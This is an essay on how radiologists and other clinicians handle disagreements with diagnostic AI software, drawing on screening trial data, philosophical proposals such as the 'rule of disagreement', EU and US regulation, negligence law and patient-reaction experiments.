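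Whether finding one cancer justifies 95 recalls is partly a value judgment. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged "normal". The recall rate would have been 15% lower than with ordinary double reading, rather than 2.5% lower, but the software group would have missed those 20 cancers.

The "normal" tag may also have prevented some disagreements. Radiologists saw it before they read the images, and they spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations. A radiologist who would otherwise have hesitated over a faint shadow might have dismissed it because of the tag, and no record would show that she had changed her mind.

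After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. Some read the "normal" examinations in the new viewer and then went back to their old one for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this using several methods, which gave similar results. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, the non-invasive form, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance.

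### What the Swedish randomised trial measured

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 Swedish women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software sent high-risk examinations to two radiologists and the rest to one, and showed the radiologists its output. According to Lehnen and colleagues, showing the output was meant to create a "beneficial bias", so that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

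Because the radiologists in MASAI saw the AI output from the start, the trial can't show how often that output changed their minds. It does test whether women are harmed when software influences the reading this early. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

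*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover interval cancers, the ones that appear after screening has missed them. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, according to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026). The plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it doesn't establish that AI support prevents interval cancers.

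Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives a specificity of 98.5% for both groups. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared as interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms before the next screening. The rise in sensitivity includes some that would have been found then, at a later stage, and others that might never have troubled the woman.

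The European panel considers the extra cancers a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The interval cancers in the AI group also included fewer invasive and fewer large tumours. Longer follow-up could show how much the earlier diagnoses helped.

### How consensus readers treat flags from the software alone

Several programmes have used AI as an extra reader and recorded which reader flagged each examination. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists and Lunit's software read the mammograms of 54,991 women, and a consensus discussion reviewed every examination that any of the three had flagged. Lehnen and colleagues used the same arrangement in Germany. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the Scottish GEMINI study, in which readers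 who had decided against a recall saw the software's output only if it suggested one.

The table shows what happened to the flags. The Swedish counts come from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*, and some of the German counts were calculated by subtraction.

| Study | Source of the flag | Flags | Women recalled | Cancers found | Cancers per 100 flags |
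|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenTrustCAD | Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 1.0 |
| ScreenTrustCAD | One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 0.5 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Software only | 861 | 149 (17%) | 10 | 1.2 |
| Lehnen and colleagues | Radiologists only | 1,041 | 414 (40%) | 13 | 1.2 |
| GEMINI | Software, after a decision not to recall | 1,345 | 55 (4.1%) | 11 | 0.8 |

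In both studies that allow the comparison, readers were much less likely to recall a woman flagged only by the software than one flagged only by a radiologist. But the women they recalled after a software-only flag were more likely to have cancer. In ScreenTrustCAD, cancer was found in 22% of these women, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after only one radiologist flagged them. The gap was smaller in the German study, at 6.7% and 3.1%.

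The 22% yield covers only the women the readers chose to recall and would be the same however many of the others had cancer, so we can't conclude from it that the readers should have recalled many more of the women whom only the software flagged. Perhaps 86 of the Swedish flags marked something a radiologist could see once it was pointed out, and the other 1,800 marked ordinary-looking tissue. If one in 500 of those 1,800 women had cancer, recalling all of them would have found about four cancers, and the readers were right not to. If one in 30 had cancer, the readers sent home 60 women with the disease.

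AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that the Swedish researchers suspect readers rely less on software than on a colleague, but say the images may simply have contained less obvious signs. Their analysis of interval cancers is still to come.

In the same study, when two radiologists had flagged an examination and the software had not, 57% of the women were recalled after discussion, and 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. When one radiologist and the software had flagged it, only 39% were recalled, but 25% of those had cancer. That is 1.4 cancers found per 100 flagged examinations in the first group and nearly 10 in the second. Cancers among the women who were not recalled would have to be very unevenly distributed between the groups to reverse this difference. When one radiologist had flagged an examination, a flag from the software was therefore much stronger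 evidence of cancer than a flag from a second radiologist, yet it led to fewer recalls.

One reason may be that the same harmless features tended to worry both radiologists, so the second opinion partly repeated the first. A consensus group can't easily learn this from experience, because it sees one result at a time, and benign is the most common result for every kind of flag, whether or not two radiologists agreed.

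### Cancers that readers dismissed

GEMINI recorded why readers rejected the software's suggestions. In 54% of the cases they did not recall, the mammogram showed no notable change from older ones. In 30% the marked region had benign features, and in 7% it contained calcium in a blood vessel. Scars, earlier investigations of the same spot and marks where nothing was visible accounted for most of the rest. These reasons can be checked, and several rest on information beyond the current image.

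The readers spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the cases. They recalled seven women from this group, three of whom had cancer. These quick decisions may have been careless, but some findings, such as a calcified artery, take only a moment to recognise. Four of the 11 cancers found with the software's help had already been through arbitration, in which readers discuss a case and decide whether to recall the woman. They had decided against recall in these four cases, and the software's suggestion reopened the question.

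To find out how often such dismissals are wrong, researchers need to know what happened to the women afterwards. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) has this information for 45,602 women from two London screening centres, with 39 months of follow-up that covered interval cancers and cancers found at the next round of screening. The researchers replaced the original second reader's decisions with those of Google's software. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that needed it under each centre's rules.

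Before arbitration, the first reader or the software had flagged 32% of the women with later interval cancers and 34% of those whose cancer appeared at the next round. After arbitration, those shares fell to 9% and 8%. The readers overruled the software on 93 women with cancer. Of these, 28 had interval cancers, 52 had cancers found at the next screening, and only 13 had cancers found at the original screening.

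Not all of these 93 cases were unjustified overrides. Warren and colleagues knew where the tumour was in 84 of them. In 36 of those, the software had marked the wrong place, and in another 24 it had marked only the tumour. A reader who looked at the mark in one of the 36 and saw healthy tissue was right about the tissue, although the woman had cancer elsewhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* similarly found that the AI system it tested flagged a quarter of women with future interval cancers but located the precise lesion in only 58% of the cases it caught.

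Comparison with older mammograms, the reason GEMINI's readers gave most often, was also involved in the dismissals of real cancers. About three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, and readers reported that these changed their decision in 66% of those cases, similar to the 60% for all arbitrated cases with earlier images. An unchanged appearance is evidence against cancer, but a slow-growing tumour can look much the same on two mammograms.

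When the software was the second reader, arbitration also raised specificity from 88.2% to 96.8%, sparing about 3,900 women a needless recall. But the readers dismissed about 117 cancers that the software or the first reader had flagged, roughly one for every 33 needless recalls avoided.

This looks like a poor trade-off by the standard behind the 2% biopsy threshold, which allows 49 needless biopsies to find one cancer, since a recall does less harm than a biopsy. But recalling all these women would not have found all 117 cancers. Some were in a different place from the mark, and a tumour that surfaced three years later might have been too small for further tests to confirm. Arbitration also missed cancers when both first readings came from humans, about one for every 42 needless recalls it avoided.

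### What doctors report and what observers see

Screening records show what doctors decided but not how they think about the software. *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers* (Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 30 clinicians who look for melanoma, 17 of them dermatologists. Twenty-five had used skin imaging with AI tools, in research or with patients.

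Experienced clinicians mostly described AI as a check on a decision they had already made. They valued it for reassurance and treated it as a real second opinion only in a small number of unclear cases. Several pointed to information the software lacked, such as the patient's other moles, how a lesion felt to the touch and whether it itched. One dermatologist described turning off a tool that tracks changes in moles because it circled every tiny difference.

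Using AI mainly for reassurance is a problem if its disagreement never makes the doctor less confident. Suppose a dermatologist becomes more confident whenever the software agrees with her, and attributes every disagreement to the software's lack of context. Her confidence can then only rise. If agreement is evidence that she is right, disagreement must be some evidence that she is wrong. She can reasonably give the two different weight, because one may be stronger evidence than the other, but she can't ignore disagreement altogether. Her habit also leaves her exposed to false confirmation when she and the software make the same mistake.

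The interviewees also recognised that inexperienced clinicians have the most to gain from an expert guide but are the least able to notice when it is wrong. Experienced clinicians could notice, but they tended to rely on their own judgment anyway.

Clinicians' actions may differ from what they say in interviews. van Voorst (2025), in *Redefining intelligence*, observed people at work in four hospitals and describes two cases. In one, a cardiologist had software that marked high-risk patients in red, meaning that someone should phone them that morning. The cardiologist did not always do so, and described reaching a decision by negotiating with a "digital colleague". In the other, staff knew they were formally responsible for overseeing an AI system, but they trusted it naively, did not understand how it worked, and contributed little critical judgment.

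Van Voorst concludes that putting a person in charge doesn't ensure that they will step in when the software errs. The observations support this, since one clear case is enough to show that oversight can be ineffective, but they don't show how common such cases are. They also don't show whether the cardiologist's negotiation with the software improved patients' outcomes, because a doctor can consider the software's output carefully and still overrule it in the wrong cases.

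PRAIM's radiologists fit neither description neatly, because they accepted about half of the alerts they saw. The design of the alerts may have helped. Unlike a red line that a doctor sees on a screen every morning, the alerts were rare, appeared after the radiologist had committed to a reading, and required an answer.

### Whether doctors keep the skill to overrule the software

A doctor is justified in overriding an AI system only if her own reading is good evidence, and regular use of the system might make that reading worse. The most direct evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some centres use software that marks possible growths on the screen during the examination.

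*Augmentation or erosion* describes a 2025 Polish study that compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using AI regularly. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) explains that finding more adenomas lowers patients' risk of bowel cancer and death.

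The study doesn't prove that AI caused the drop, because it compared two periods and didn't randomly assign doctors to use the software. If the later patients were healthier or the doctors were busier, the doctors would have found fewer adenomas without losing any skill. The result also applies to spotting growths on video. A radiologist deciding whether a visible mass is benign uses a different skill, which might fade more slowly or not at all. *Learning and deskilling effects* notes that there is still little evidence on whether such software makes doctors better or worse over time.

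The screening trials can't show whether radiologists become worse at reading alone, because they measure how well radiologists and software perform together. If radiologists in MASAI had become worse, the software might have made up for it and left the results unchanged. Eisemann and colleagues add that radiologists were still learning to use the software during PRAIM, so their behaviour may have changed since.

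A loss of skill would change what the radiologist in version A should believe, even if the software and the image stayed the same. In the earlier example, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 raised the chance of cancer from 1% to 9%. If her reading deteriorates until 2% of the masses she calls benign are cancer, the same flag should raise it to about 17%. Her second look would also be less reliable, because she would more often fail to see what the software had marked.

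She might not notice the change. When an alert catches a cancer she missed, the patient is still diagnosed and the programme's results stay good. In a system like PRAIM's, however, the radiologist commits to a reading before the alert appears. A hospital that keeps those first readings can count how many confirmed cancers she found unaided and compare the figure from year to year.

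## Rules and responsibility for settling a disagreement

A hospital has to decide who makes the final decision when a doctor and a diagnostic AI system disagree. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a well-known "rule of disagreement". If an autonomous diagnostic AI system contradicts the initial diagnosis of the physician in charge, another physician must give a second opinion. If the system agrees with the initial diagnosis, the physician in charge can go ahead.

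### The argument for a second doctor

Kempt and Nagel start from second opinions between doctors. They adopt the equal weight view, so the physician in charge can't dismiss a colleague's opinion without justification. The two doctors can settle a disagreement by exchanging reasons. One may persuade the other, or they may agree that they need another test. The doctors share responsibility for the diagnosis.

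A radiologist can discuss a case with a second doctor but not with software, because her reasons have no effect on its score. If she could adjust its settings, she might keep adjusting them until its output matched her diagnosis, and it would no longer be a check on her reading. She therefore has to justify her diagnosis against an output that she can't question or ignore. Kempt and Nagel argue that the software's accuracy doesn't allow her to simply adopt its answer, because nobody would then be responsible for a mistake, whereas a second doctor could be held responsible.

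Kempt and Nagel support this with an analogy. A physician asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees with her diagnosis, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we would not allow her to adopt his diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. But his report is still as good evidence about the patient as it was when he wrote it, and she would be wrong to ignore it. The analogy better supports the narrower claim that some living person must answer for the decision, and the physician in charge can be that person.

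The rule works only if the doctor commits to a diagnosis before she sees the system's output. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that physicians may wait for the output and then construct a diagnosis to fit it. One remedy they suggest is software that responds only after the doctor has given her view, as the German safety net does.

The rule also needs a definition of "contradict". Kempt and Nagel write that a second opinion is necessary when the system deviates "too far" from the doctor, but don't say how far that is. The definition affects how much work the rule creates. In the German PRAIM study, the software's alerts and "normal" tags conflicted with a radiologist's reading in about 4% of the examinations read with it. Lunit's default threshold flags about 22% of examinations without cancer, so applying the rule at that threshold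 could give second doctors several times as much to read.

### Mistakes the rule would miss

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the rule leaves cases of agreement unexamined. A doctor and a system can reach the same conclusion for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If the system is too opaque for a doctor to find out why it disagrees with her, she also can't find out why it agrees. Jongsma and Sand conclude that the rule should require another physician's opinion whether the system agrees or disagrees. That would make diagnosis slower than it was without AI, which they consider a strong reason to reject the rule.

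The rule misses false confirmation, but physicians are usually much less likely to be wrong when the AI agrees with them than when it disagrees. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, when exactly one of the two was right, it was the AI 78% of the time. When physician and AI gave the same answer, the physician was wrong at most 44 times out of 517 (9%). A second doctor would therefore find far more mistakes per case by reviewing disagreements, but would still miss up to a fifth of the physicians' initial mistakes. A hospital could also have the second doctor review a random sample of the agreed cases, to estimate how common such mistakes are without reviewing every case twice.

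A second doctor may also share the first one's bias. Suppose the software is right in 60 of 100 disagreements and the first doctor in the other 40. An independent second doctor who is right 80% of the time would settle 80 cases correctly. But if she learned to read scans in the same department and overlooks the same signs, she might be right in 36 of the 40 cases her colleague got right and only 24 of the 60 he got wrong. She would then settle 60 cases correctly, the same number as if the hospital always followed the software. The Swedish screening figures suggest this can happen, since a second radiologist's flag added much less evidence of cancer than the software's flag. Reading the images before hearing her colleague's view would make the second doctor less likely to copy his mistakes, but it wouldn't remove blind spots they share.

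### Mistakes, malfunctions and meaningful disagreements

Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, argue that the right response depends on what caused the conflict. They imagine a physician who uses an AI system with three breast patients:

- **A mistake:** the physician copies the wrong information about earlier cancer treatment from the first patient's file, and the system has the correct information.
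- **A malfunction:** the system misreads the second patient's images and reports very late-stage cancer in someone with no complaints.
- **A meaningful disagreement:** the physician finds no cancer in the third patient and the system finds an early one. She can see how it might have reached that result, and she isn't certain enough to reject it outright.

If a mistake or malfunction caused the disagreement, the side without the error should prevail. In a meaningful disagreement, the physician decides, because software can't bear responsibility. Kempt and colleagues call this her "prerogative to be wrong". She can therefore break the tie herself, without the second doctor whom the rule of disagreement requires. But she needs reasons for rejecting the system's diagnosis, just as she would for rejecting a colleague's.

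These categories are easier to apply afterwards than at the time. When the flag appears in version A, the radiologist doesn't yet know whether she overlooked something, the software failed, or the image supports both readings, and settling the disagreement is mostly a matter of finding out which.

It is also unclear which outputs qualify as meaningful. Kempt and colleagues first require the physician to understand how the system reached its diagnosis, which few systems make possible. But they then let even a surprising result count if she deliberately used the system to analyse evidence in a way she couldn't herself. This looser condition covers almost every flag that isn't an obvious error.

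### Three approaches to the pulmonary embolism case

Pozzi and colleagues argue that deferring to the AI, overruling it and asking a second doctor all fail as general policies. They test each on the case of Dr Parker and PE-TER, the hypothetical system that recommends a full dose of anticoagulants for a patient with a small clot in the lung.

The decision is hard because up to 30% of patients with an untreated pulmonary embolism die, but a clot this small may not need treatment, and this patient has a high risk of bleeding. Clinical guidelines allow the physician some discretion. PE-TER has been in routine use for over five years and performs about as well as clinicians.

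If Dr Parker deferred to PE-TER, she would set aside what she had learned from the patient in person. If she simply overruled it, she might miss the compromise of a short course of anticoagulants. Asking a second physician would take time, and treatment for an embolism works only if it starts promptly. The second physician might also recommend a different treatment, such as clot-dissolving drugs, leaving Dr Parker with three opinions.

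The objection about delay applies to emergencies more than to cancer screening, where a woman with a small breast mass can usually wait a day for another radiologist. The criticism of overruling is also limited, because the guidelines that Pozzi and colleagues cite, from bodies such as the World Health Organization, recommend only that clinicians be *able* to override an AI system. Pozzi and colleagues accept this but complain that the guidelines don't specify when overriding is appropriate. Their example of a harmful override comes from outside medicine. In 2015, five people suffered serious injuries on a rollercoaster at Alton Towers, a British theme park, after someone overruled a computerised safety system.

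Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no standard protocol should govern every case, because the right response depends on the source of the disagreement. If PE-TER didn't have the record of past bleeding, for example, Dr Parker could enter it and run the system again. If the disagreement is about which risk matters more, she should ask the patient.

This advice is useful when the doctor has time to follow it, but it doesn't cover cases where she has to treat the patient before she can identify the source of the disagreement. Pozzi and Jongsma leave open how to tell which disagreements need resolving. Without a default, similar patients may receive different care depending on who is on duty.

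A hospital can write a protocol for a single task even if no protocol suits every disagreement. For mammograms, it might require a second reader whenever the radiologist wants to dismiss a high-scoring AI flag. In emergencies, it might let the physician decide alone and have a colleague review the case the next day.

### Blame, responsibility and justification

Suppose the radiologist in version A looks again at the flagged spot, finds nothing and puts the chance of cancer at just over 1%. She overrides the flag and plans a follow-up in six months. The spot turns out to be cancer, and the patient sues her. If her estimate was well supported, the override was justified. The lawsuit doesn't change that, because it adds nothing to the evidence she had when she decided.

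The prospect of blame can still change what she does. As explained earlier, a 2% threshold for biopsy treats one missed cancer as equivalent to 49 needless biopsies. Suppose she also counts the consequences to herself of dismissing a correct flag as equivalent to another 50 needless biopsies. Her threshold falls to 1%, and she orders a biopsy for a patient whose own interests favour waiting, even though her view of the mass hasn't changed.

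Kempt and colleagues think a physician remains responsible for a wrong diagnosis but may deserve less blame if she consulted an AI system than if she refused to. This seems fair, since she considered more of the available evidence. They also suggest she deserves less blame if the system agreed with her wrong diagnosis. If hospitals and courts adopted that view, agreeing with the system would be safer for the physician, even when her own evidence was better. Kempt and colleagues worry about a related effect, that physicians will stop suggesting rare diseases if an AI system may contradict them.

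### The "clinician in the loop" as a safeguard

Regulators often rely on doctors to catch an AI system's mistakes. In his BMJ article, Toro-Tobon notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. He argues that this "clinician in the loop" model shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. It depends on doctors reliably detecting a complex system's errors while they are caring for patients and have little time to spare.

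The experiments described earlier give good reason to doubt that assumption. In the study by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. Review can still help, as radiologists in PRAIM caught cancers that the software had tagged as normal. The evidence counts against making the doctor the only safeguard. A developer or hospital can also look for patterns across thousands of cases that a doctor treating one patient would not notice.

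Some diagnostic tools rely more than others on the doctor to check their output. Toro-Tobon points out that regulators treat diagnostic software in radiology as a medical device, whereas general-purpose chatbots and hospitals' own risk scores are often unregulated. With those tools, the doctor may be the only person who checks the output.

### What European and US law require

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include medical devices that an outside body has to assess before sale. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The article protects a radiologist's power to reject the flag in version A, but doesn't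 specify when she should.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the category of system.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software must let a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for the exemption, however well it explains its output, so mammography products need FDA review.

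A program that suggests diagnoses from a written case history might qualify if it showed its sources. But a doctor who can review the basis for a recommendation may still misjudge it. In the dermatology experiment, physicians often gave up a correct answer when they thought a source passage supported the AI's wrong one.

### When an override could be negligent

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* considers how English courts should treat these cases. Under the 1957 *Bolam* judgment, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts. The 1997 *Bolitho* judgment added that this opinion must be logically defensible. The article argues that a doctor is therefore not negligent merely for overriding an AI system that is more accurate than the average doctor, since the system may not be more accurate than that particular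 doctor with that particular patient.

The article proposes that a doctor should have a duty to follow an AI recommendation only if using the system is lawful and suits the patient. A body such as NICE, which issues guidance for the National Health Service, must also have endorsed the system, and the doctor must be able to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. If all these conditions are met, a doctor who departs from the recommendation should have to give a clinical reason. A doctor can also be negligent for *following* a recommendation, for instance if it contradicts clear signs in the patient or if she uses the software for something it wasn't designed to do.

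The requirement that the doctor understand the recommendation is the most doubtful of these conditions. A radiologist who can't tell why accurate software flagged a mass can still order an ultrasound, and a court could reasonably expect her to. The article says that doctors who want to *follow* an unexplained output may have to investigate further when the stakes are grave. Doctors who want to override one seem to have at least as much reason to investigate.

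The outcome of such a case can depend on records. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. The article suggests that courts could reason similarly when a hospital has kept no record of an AI output or of how the doctor weighed it.

The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for cancer screening, because a missed cancer may not be found for two years. By then, a hospital that deleted its logs after six months might be unable to show what the software returned. A radiologist who writes down her first reading, the software's output and her reason for overriding it has much better evidence that the decision was justified.

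The article also discusses automatically sending high-stakes cases to another doctor, especially when the system reports low confidence, and setting up standing hospital panels of specialists in medicine, data science, law and ethics. A panel would be too slow for most individual patients but could look for patterns in past disagreements. Doctors could also tell the patient about both recommendations and decide with them. The article warns against asking patients to judge which source is right, since they usually can't assess either one.

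### What patients conclude from a disagreement

*Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, by Madanay and two colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,606 US adults imagined having a scan for lung cancer. Each participant read a randomly assigned result. In one version, much like version A of the breast case, the radiologist put the risk of cancer at 1% to 2% and recommended another scan in six months, while the AI put it at 5% to 15% and recommended more imaging immediately. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist's recommendation on a six-point scale.

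| What participants read | Average agreement with the radiologist |
|---|---|
| Radiologist only | 4.57 |
| Radiologist and AI agreed | 4.55 |
| Radiologist recommended more testing than the AI | 4.63 |
| Radiologist recommended less testing than the AI | 4.01 |

Only the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI lost support among participants, who also rated her as a worse provider and were less likely to recommend her to family and friends. A radiologist who agreed with the AI got no more support than one who worked alone.

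Some of this reaction is reasonable, because the AI's warning is evidence of cancer and should make waiting six months less attractive. But participants didn't know who was right, and a single disagreement is weak evidence that a radiologist is bad at her job. Participants were also only imagining their results, and real patients might respond differently to a doctor they knew. If real patients do react as the participants did, a radiologist who wants to keep their confidence has another reason to order more tests than she thinks necessary.

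General attitudes to medicine also mattered. People who usually prefer more medical intervention agreed more with the radiologist who recommended extra testing. Those who usually prefer less intervention disagreed with her, but they didn't significantly favour the radiologist who recommended waiting.

Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patients' trust in doctors* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI simulated a doctor called Alex in online consultations. When a chatbot disagreed with Dr Alex, participants thought the medical question was more uncertain and the doctor was lazier. When the chatbot agreed, they were more confident in the recommendation, unlike Madanay's participants. Both effects appeared only when participants perceived Dr Alex as more human-like, so they may not apply to a familiar doctor in a clinic.

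The researchers differ slightly on how a doctor should tell patients about a disagreement. Cheng Chen suggests the doctor could do it implicitly, by saying that a tool has highlighted a few points worth exploring. Chen's colleague Sundar recommends drawing attention to the disagreement and explaining why it might have happened. For instance, the AI's data may have come mostly from white, Western patients, and the patient may not be white or Western.

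The implicit wording may protect the patient's trust, but it omits that the software contradicted the doctor. A patient who reads both results in her electronic record, as Madanay's participants did, may feel misled. Pozzi and colleagues argue that when the doctor and the system agree on the evidence but not on treatment, the doctor acquires a duty to be transparent with the patient.

Sundar's approach is more honest, provided the explanation is true. A radiologist shouldn't blame the training data unless she knows what was in it and has reason to think it affected this result. If she doesn't know why the software flagged the mass, she can say so and tell the patient what she did to check it.
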